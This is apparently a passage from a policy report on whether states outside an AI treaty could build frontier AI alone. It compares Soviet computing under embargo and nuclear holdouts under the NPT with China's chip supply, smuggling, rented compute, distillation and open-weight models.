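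The Soviets chose IBM's System/360, a family of large computers introduced in 1964 that could share programs, as their model. In 1966 a Moscow institute under the designer Sergei Lebedev issued a report on a similar Soviet family that praised parts of IBM's, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. The project, called Ryad ("row"), became public in 1967. Five Eastern European countries joined in 1969, and the CIA concluded that the partners apparently made the final decision to follow IBM that year. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey of the project, calls the result "effectively a reverse engineering" of System/360.

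By copying IBM, the Soviet Union avoided much of the research and most of the cost of writing software. Its Ryad computer project was also short of experienced people. A participant recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that the project hired many new graduates, and calls them the decisive factor in adopting IBM's software. Planners hoped to have 35,000 Ryad machines running across the Warsaw Pact by 1980.

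The copies came late, though. CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a secret assessment that the agency released in 2010, compares the dates when each country first delivered equivalent products:

| Technology | Soviet lag behind the United States |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| Minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Ryad mainframes | 7–8 years |
| Large software systems | 5–10 years |
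| Supercomputers | At least 9 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 years |

The dates understate the Soviet lag, because a first delivery could mean a handful of unreliable machines. After accounting for quantity, quality and price, the analysts put Ryad about four years further behind.

The lag hardly changed in a decade of copying. Western experts put it at three to ten years when Time wrote about the blocked sale, and a separate CIA report from November 1985 gave four to ten. The second generation of Ryad machines was as late as the first. But a constant lag in years is a large gap in a technology that improves quickly. If performance doubles every d years, a country that is L years behind has machines weaker by a factor of

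2^(L/d).

With a seven-year lag and a doubling every two years (a round number for illustration), Soviet machines would always be about 11 times weaker.

### Buying and stealing

In 1970 Soviet leaders set up Directorate T, a KGB unit for collecting foreign science and technology. A declassified assessment in the US National Archives puts its size at about 1,000 officers. In 1981 the West learned how much the unit was collecting, when a KGB colonel, Vladimir Vetrov, began working for French intelligence. He photographed and handed over 4,000 documents, according to *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss 1996).

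The US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes two programmes. One sought documents and single examples of Western equipment for Soviet designers to study. Its budget was about half a billion roubles (roughly $1.4 billion) a year. In the early 1980s, military industries submitted more than 3,500 requests a year, and the collectors satisfied about a third of them. They brought back 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware and about 100,000 documents a year. One American machine for testing memory chips saved Soviet engineers several hundred man-years of work.

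The other programme bought equipment in bulk for production lines, often through intermediaries who hid its destination. In about ten years the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics.

The Pentagon published this to argue for tighter controls, so it had reason to stress how much the Soviets gained. It still expected them to keep depending on Western innovation, mainly because of poor incentives, rigid bureaucracy and secrecy at home. Theft on this scale helped the Soviet Union follow Western technology but not overtake it.

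### Why missiles were easier than computers

Soviet weapons programmes did far better. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, with the help of spies inside the American project. It put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first person in 1961. By the early 1970s it had rough nuclear parity with the United States. In 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*, the Pentagon still judged that Soviet tanks, artillery and air defences matched or beat Western ones, while the United States led in fast data processing and microelectronics.

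Much of the difference comes from quantity. A missile force needs only thousands of good products, and a government can devote its best engineers and materials to them. The CIA thought the Soviet Union had enough computers for high-priority projects that needed only a few. The Soviet Union built five to ten Elbrus computers, its most ambitious model, each year. The American firm Cray delivered an average of seven supercomputers a year, though these were much more powerful. Missile designers could also work around bad parts. Soviet long-range missiles carried three computers in case one failed, while the American Minuteman carried one, and the CIA knew of no Soviet missile test that had failed because of the onboard computers.

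Civilian computing needed many more chips. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or about 60,000 to 600,000. Large orders also made Western chips better, because engineers at a factory making millions of chips quickly learn which steps ruin them. Soviet factories had few civilian customers to learn from, and some officials did not want more because they feared computers would weaken the state's control of information.

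Computers also became obsolete faster than weapons. A hydrogen bomb from 1960 could still destroy a city in 1980, when a computer of the same age was nearly useless. In December 1976 a Japanese firm handed over a complete factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, for making plated-wire memory, which keeps its data when the power fails. The firm itself stopped making such memory that year.

The Yerevan factory also shows how little an import could do by itself. It was designed to make 120 million bits a year. In its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5% of its capacity for that period, because the quality of Soviet metals was too poor.

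It is harder to say how much damage the embargo did. The CIA's long list of reasons for the lag includes production quotas, managers with no incentive to take risks, and secrecy between institutes, but not export controls. Bulgaria, which was under the same embargo, began making a large disk drive about four years before the Soviet Union announced its own. But the CIA's analysts thought that complete factories or detailed production know-how from the West could close particular gaps for a time, and CoCom existed partly to prevent such sales. The embargo probably lengthened a lag that the Soviet economy would have had anyway, and a better-run economy might have done considerably better under the same restrictions.

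If the parties to an AI treaty kept improving their models, an outsider under embargo would be in the position of Soviet computer makers, trying to catch up with advancing technology. If the parties halted frontier development, the outsider would only have to match a fixed level of technology, as Soviet bomb designers did. It might also be able to steal what it needed, because a trained AI model is much closer to a program than to a microprocessor. The CIA estimated that Soviet engineers took one to four years to copy a Western microprocessor, whereas a novice could copy a program immediately.

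### Four nuclear states outside the treaty

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. None of the four has published full accounts, so their spending is hard to compare, but the political damage they suffered is clearer. The starting dates below are approximate because none of these programmes began with a single public decision.

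| State | Time to a first device | Main outside help | Political price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | About 10 years, 1957 to 1967 | French reactor and plutonium plant | A promise to Washington not to test or declare its weapons |
| India | About 10 years, 1964 to 1974 | Canadian reactor, American heavy water | Decades with little foreign nuclear trade |
| Pakistan | 12 to 15 years from 1972, with tests in 1998 | Centrifuge designs stolen in the Netherlands, Western parts, Chinese help | Cuts in American aid |
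| North Korea | About 26 years, 1980 to 2006 | Soviet training and a research reactor, later Pakistani centrifuges | UN sanctions and deep isolation |

India had a strong motive to build a bomb, having lost a border war to China in 1962 and seen China test a bomb in 1964, as the National Security Archive recounts. The United States considered offering scientific projects to raise India's prestige without a bomb, but India already had the means to make one. Canada had supplied a reactor called CIRUS under lax safeguards, and India turned its spent fuel into plutonium for a test in May 1974, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). India described the test as a peaceful explosion.

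Most of this help came from countries that were selling civilian technology or supporting a friend, and much of it came before suppliers had agreed on common rules. North Korea came closest to managing alone and took the longest, but it succeeded despite being the poorest and most isolated of the four. Denying technology seems to have delayed these programmes a good deal without stopping them. The delay was still useful. South Africa, which also built bombs outside the treaty, gave them up and joined it in 1991.

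### How Washington and Moscow restrained the others

There are two common explanations of the NPT. BASIC, a security think tank, describes it as a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons agreed never to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. The other explanation is that the treaty is a cartel the superpowers imposed on everyone else.

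Coe and Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the regime needed both voluntary restraint by most states and coercion of a few. Most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers and would stay out if their neighbours did. A few wanted the bomb regardless, and if they got it, others would follow. The superpowers could coerce those few only because most states needed no coercion. They also had to act together, because if the United States punished a state and the Soviet Union protected it, the Soviet Union would gain a client and the punishment would fail.

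In the 1950s, each superpower still saw advantages in helping certain allies develop nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman think both governments changed their minds after seeing how independent France and China became once they had, or nearly had, the bomb. The two governments reached their understanding privately and sometimes disguised it. Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the treaty, and found support for it.

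In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti agrees that the superpowers colluded but doubts this explanation. He thinks they wanted to stabilise Europe because they had become able to destroy each other, and that Moscow feared a West German bomb most. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said that Indian or Pakistani nuclear weapons would cause no serious international tension, but West German ones would raise the danger of a third world war. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test, partly because a nuclear India might balance China. Washington made similar exceptions for its friends, including Israel and Pakistan.

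Nuti's account fits the exceptions better. It also makes the cooperation look less dependable, because each superpower enforced the rule mainly when it had nothing more urgent to protect.

The Indian test did lead to one lasting piece of cooperation, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) traces how it began. Kissinger admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards on India had been "lousy" too, and he wanted a small, quiet meeting of the main nuclear exporters. By December 1974 the Soviet Union had agreed to attend, but France, an American ally, had not. France had refused to sign the NPT and did not want to look like part of a cartel. West Germany and Japan were unlikely to come without France.

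Kissinger won over the French by promising that the group would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and keep its meetings confidential. The seven founders first met in London in April 1975 and agreed on guidelines that autumn. They would sell listed nuclear items only under international inspection and show restraint in selling the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

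Because the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group needed consensus, they agreed on weak rules. Canada wanted inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, but France would accept inspections only of what a supplier had sold. The guidelines were voluntary and could not stop a country from developing the technology itself. They also left out dual-use goods such as inverters, ordinary industrial devices that can control the power supply of centrifuges. In 1978 and 1979, British officials discovered that the network of A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's centrifuge programme, had been trying to buy them. The group stopped meeting in 1978 and resumed only after the Gulf War revealed how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced. It later made an exception to its rules for India, even though India's nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

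The Quincy Institute notes that Washington and Moscow concluded many of their nonproliferation agreements while they intensely distrusted each other. Distrust may therefore hinder rivals less in restraining other countries than in limiting themselves. Washington and Beijing might find it easier to agree on which AI chips to keep from other countries than on how many each may own. But chips are dual-use goods, which the first nuclear list left out.

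### How much the treaty explains

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that an American president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. There are nine today. More than 30 countries have explored building nuclear weapons, so lack of interest alone doesn't explain the low number.

The treaty was not the only reason states went without the bomb. Many members had already decided against it before they joined, so a simple comparison of members with holdouts wrongly credits their restraint to the treaty. Bell (2023) reviews research that attributes much of the restraint to American policy, including pressure on West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan and sanctions on states that started programmes. Several of these efforts worked through the treaty, often with the aim of persuading a reluctant government to sign it, so the effects of American policy and the treaty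 are difficult to separate.

*Coercing Allies* (2013) argues that American pressure stopped Taiwan and South Korea but not Israel and Pakistan because denial worked and punishment did not. This fits the history of the holdouts, which accepted the political consequences but still needed the reactors, designs and parts.

Coe and Vaynman conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the treaty and its enforcement together substantially reduced proliferation. Their argument holds even if some members are insincere, because a government that would build a bomb if its neighbour did can safely hold back when it expects the neighbour to be stopped. That expectation probably explains more of the restraint than the treaty's text does, but it depended on two superpowers that already had nuclear weapons and were willing to stop everyone else from getting them.

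## Could a state outside the agreement build frontier AI alone?

To build frontier AI, a state needs chip designers, chip-making machines, fast memory, electricity, data, researchers and a lot of money. China has some of each, but it is short of fast memory and its chip-making machines are not good enough. Russia, North Korea and the Gulf states do not make advanced AI chips, so they would depend on what they could stockpile, rent or download.

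### Huawei's chips

Huawei, the telecommunications company, is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022.

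Huawei's most immediate problem is high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data. Chinese firms bought roughly 13 million stacks of foreign memory before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate for this year's chips shows where the memory comes from:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
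| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower kind, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the share of Huawei chips with Chinese-made memory at about 16%. That figure matches the 240,000 in the table, so it probably leaves out the 950PR. If the 950PR's memory is Chinese too, the share rises to about two-thirds, but much of that memory is too slow for some kinds of work.

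If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI also made a very optimistic estimate for 2030, in which Chinese memory production grows 18-fold. Huawei would then make chips with the computing power of 12 to 18 million H100s a year, which is still less than Nvidia makes in 2026.

China also can't buy the best machines for printing circuits, because the United States and the Netherlands have blocked ASML from selling them there since 2019. SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, uses older machines that need several passes to print the finest features, which is slower and more expensive. Its chips hold about half as many transistors per square millimetre as TSMC's. According to an article on SoylentNews, the bank JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to make an Ascend processor, while TSMC takes about three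 to make similar chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

Huawei hopes to get around this by stacking layers of circuits. It is trying the method in a phone chip this year and plans to use it in AI chips from 2030. Export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers together, so China can still import them. But Nvidia is expected to stack layers of denser circuits in 2028.

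Huawei's software is also a weakness, because its tools for coordinating the chips in a large training run are much less mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. It could not complete the run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

DeepSeek has since made progress and is now training its next flagship model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. The company said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported. Serving users is easier than training because small groups of chips can process requests separately. The V4.1 Flash deployment therefore shows that China can run good models on its own hardware, but a successful V5 would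 be much better evidence that it can train them. The consultant Paul Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out, in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

### How much of China's computing is American

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it had about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, its cost at $6.4 billion, and the power for its computers at 170 megawatts.

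A site this size is small by American standards but large by the standards of the proposed treaties. If each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, as in the earlier examples, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take

10²⁶ ÷ (81,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.1 million seconds,

or about 36 days. The site would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft in under nine hours. Huawei's weaker software would make both times longer, but probably not by enough to matter.

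Most of China's computing power still depends on American chip designs. The Russian technology site ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress expects the computing power available to China to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million by the end of 2027. About 65% of the 2027 total would be on US-designed chips. That total includes 2.8 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies would rent abroad. Without those, China would have about 6 million, roughly half of that on US-designed chips.

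Legal chip sales to China have contributed less than Washington expected. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, began considering licences for Nvidia's H200 chip case by case in January 2026 under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). AI Central reports that Chinese customs officers received orders to block the chip that same month. Washington required the chips to stay in China, but Beijing told companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad. As of April, Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. This year Chinese companies did buy more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the export limits.

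Smuggling has brought in more, though nobody knows exactly how much. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI (2026). At about one kilowatt per H100, that would equal about 1.5 million H100s, close to the top of Epoch AI's range for the end of 2025. Enforcement can reduce the flow. After Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

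Chinese companies have also rented chips they could not import. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months.

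The United States moved to close this route on 19 November 2026. Under the new rule, anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing to a company based in China or another restricted country. The threshold is equal to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed and counts linked data centres together. Existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

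Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. A person familiar with the company told The Business Times that computing inside China could not make up the difference (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

### Power, data, researchers and money

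China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. The extra electricity helps China run inefficient chips, but it cannot replace chips China lacks. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing for the same power, according to a SemiAnalysis figure in Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

Chinese developers have no clear advantage in data either. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* points out that they train mostly on the same internet as American developers, and only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. The later stages of training increasingly need specialised data, such as worked examples of difficult tasks, and China's industry for producing it is still young.

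China has produced many good AI researchers, but a lot of them work in America. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet it has built strong models. This suggests that China is shorter of chips than of people who know how to use them.

Money is more of a constraint. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, more than twenty times the Chinese figure, according to The News International's *US China AI gap hits near zero, Stanford report shows*. That comparison leaves out much of China's state funding. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that Goldman Sachs expected five large American technology companies to spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, compared with $102 billion for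 four Chinese companies. A determined government could find more money, but it could not quickly get more memory chips with it.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The gap now seems to be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that it could reach nine months. On one index that combines many tests, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47.

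Stanford's AI Index found an American lead of only 2.7% in March 2026. It used rankings of which answers people prefer, and people may not notice a difference that shows up in harder tasks. Comparing public models can also understate the American lead, because American companies often wait months to release their best models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead to account for this.

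China would be further behind if it could not learn from American models through distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. IFP estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation closes about half of that gap.

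Suppose that the lead grows with the logarithm of the computing ratio R, so that

lead = 13 × ln R ÷ ln 16 months.

Losing the rented chips in IFP's forecast for 2027 would raise R from 16 to about 23, and the lead before distillation from 13 months to nearly 15. These figures probably understate the loss for companies like Moonshot, which trained mainly on rented chips.

American companies are trying to stop distillation too. Anthropic reports early evidence that hiding its models' reasoning and blocking suspicious users have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. But a customer who uses a model to write software still sees the code and most of the actions the model takes, and can train another model on those. Developers also learn from published research and from knowing that something is possible. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2,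 a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

### Do export controls slow China down?

Supporters of export controls can point to Huawei's output, since the controls restrict the memory and machines the company needs. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to the controls. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would have given it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 (CFR).

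Critics, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, answer that China should stay dependent on American technology, because cutting it off gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei and help improve its products. When developers run difficult workloads on Huawei's Ascend chips, they find software faults that Huawei can then fix. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba told investors that Chinese laboratories will increasingly have to rely on domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* connects the controls with faster chip production in China and with models that need less computing.

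Supporters reply that Beijing decided to become self-sufficient anyway. Its blocking of the H200 is good evidence for this, because it protected Huawei's market by turning down better chips than Huawei could make. But the controls may still have influenced the decision, since by then Washington had been restricting chips for more than three years and could do so again.

Both sides may be right about different periods. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but he also expects China to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. The Soviet computer industry never caught up under a similar embargo, but China has a much stronger commercial electronics industry than the Soviet Union had. The evidence favours the view that controls will slow China for the rest of this decade. After that, a lot depends on whether China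 can make its own lithography machines.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* raises a different objection, that national chip totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one leading laboratory. A government that did this could train a very large model, but it would leave its other companies short of chips. The laboratory would also need chips for experiments and for serving users, so being able to train a very large model would not show that it could keep up.

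### China outside a Western agreement

If the United States and its allies agreed to limit AI and China refused to join, China could keep developing frontier AI. It would progress more slowly than it does now, because it would lose access to imported memory, rented chips and eventually new American models to learn from.

The outcome would depend on how strict the Western limit was. ChinaTalk concludes that American companies would lose part of their lead, but probably not all of it, if they slowed down by limiting their computing or their use of AI in research. If they instead delayed each model's release by six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy it, so the gap might hardly change.

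Under a complete halt, Chinese developers would have a fixed target seven to nine months ahead and could still study the models that Americans had already released. In Gan's model of a pause, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up. After catching up, China would have no leader to copy and would still be short of chips, but it would be ahead of the countries that had stopped. A Western agreement without China could therefore support a moderate slowdown but probably not a long halt.

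### A small state outside a US–China agreement

A state outside the agreement would be in a much weaker position if China joined. The agreement would then cover Huawei, SMIC and China's memory makers as well as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that state would have nowhere to buy new chips legally.

Beijing is preparing legal tools it could use for this. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites or apps. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Beijing could also use such controls to protect its own companies, and the proposal does not commit it to enforcing a treaty.

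The Gulf states have the money and energy for large data centres, but they depend on foreign chips. In 2023 a research institute in the United Arab Emirates trained its Falcon 180B model on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips that it rented from Amazon. Sending advanced chips to the Emirates now requires an American licence unless everyone involved has prior approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Russia and North Korea are on the same restricted list as China, but neither has a chip industry like Huawei's to rely on instead.

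A government that expected to stay outside the treaty could stockpile chips before it took effect. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million, which a Gulf state could easily afford. Together, these chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten months.

How fast this stockpile loses value depends on what the treaty's members do. Suppose that 10% of the chips fail each year, an invented rate. After t years, 0.9ᵗ of them still work. If the members keep racing and their largest training runs keep doubling every six months, the stock's strength relative to those runs falls to 0.9ᵗ ÷ 4ᵗ. If the members stop, the target stays fixed, and better algorithms could even make the old chips more useful. At the threefold yearly improvement mentioned earlier, their effective strength becomes 0.9ᵗ × 3ᵗ:

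| Years after purchase | Chips still working | Strength against a growing frontier | Strength against a fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 81% | 5% | 7 times |
| 4 | 66% | 0.3% | 53 times |

Chip failures matter far less here than obsolescence. Past generations of chips stayed in use for frontier training for about four years, according to the Institute for Progress, but their owners could keep adding newer ones, which a state outside the agreement could not do without suppliers.

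The figures in the last column are probably too high, because algorithms would improve more slowly if the world's leading laboratories had stopped and the treaty restricted their research. But they show why a long halt would have to deal with existing chips as well as new ones. As in the Soviet case, an outsider could reach the frontier much more easily if it had stopped advancing.

Renting chips would give an outsider less computing power. A company from a restricted country could rent up to about 750 H100s from one data centre without triggering November's rule, though other sanctions might still prevent it. That many chips would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The company could rent from several unconnected data centres, but it could not easily use all the chips for one training run.

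### A state that only runs existing models

Running a frontier model takes far fewer resources than building one. Most leading Chinese AI companies let anyone download their best models, so a state with no AI industry can have a model less than a year behind the frontier.

The hardware needed to run a model is also easy to hide. The model behind Zhipu's GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. At one byte each, they take up 750 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so ten could hold the model and 16 would leave enough memory to run it. A cluster of 16 H100s is the largest that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. It could serve a research team or a group of hackers, but serving a whole population would take many more chips.

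A state could also train a downloaded model further. MIRI's draft limits additional training on older models to 10²³ FLOP, which would take 100 H100s about a month. That much training might make the model much better at a particular task, such as finding weaknesses in software, without producing a new frontier model.

A treaty could stop companies from releasing better models, but it could not recall the ones already in circulation. China's draft export controls would not keep those models from an outside state either, because the controls exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. An outside state would keep the models it had downloaded, so other countries would need defences against AI at that level even if every party kept the treaty.
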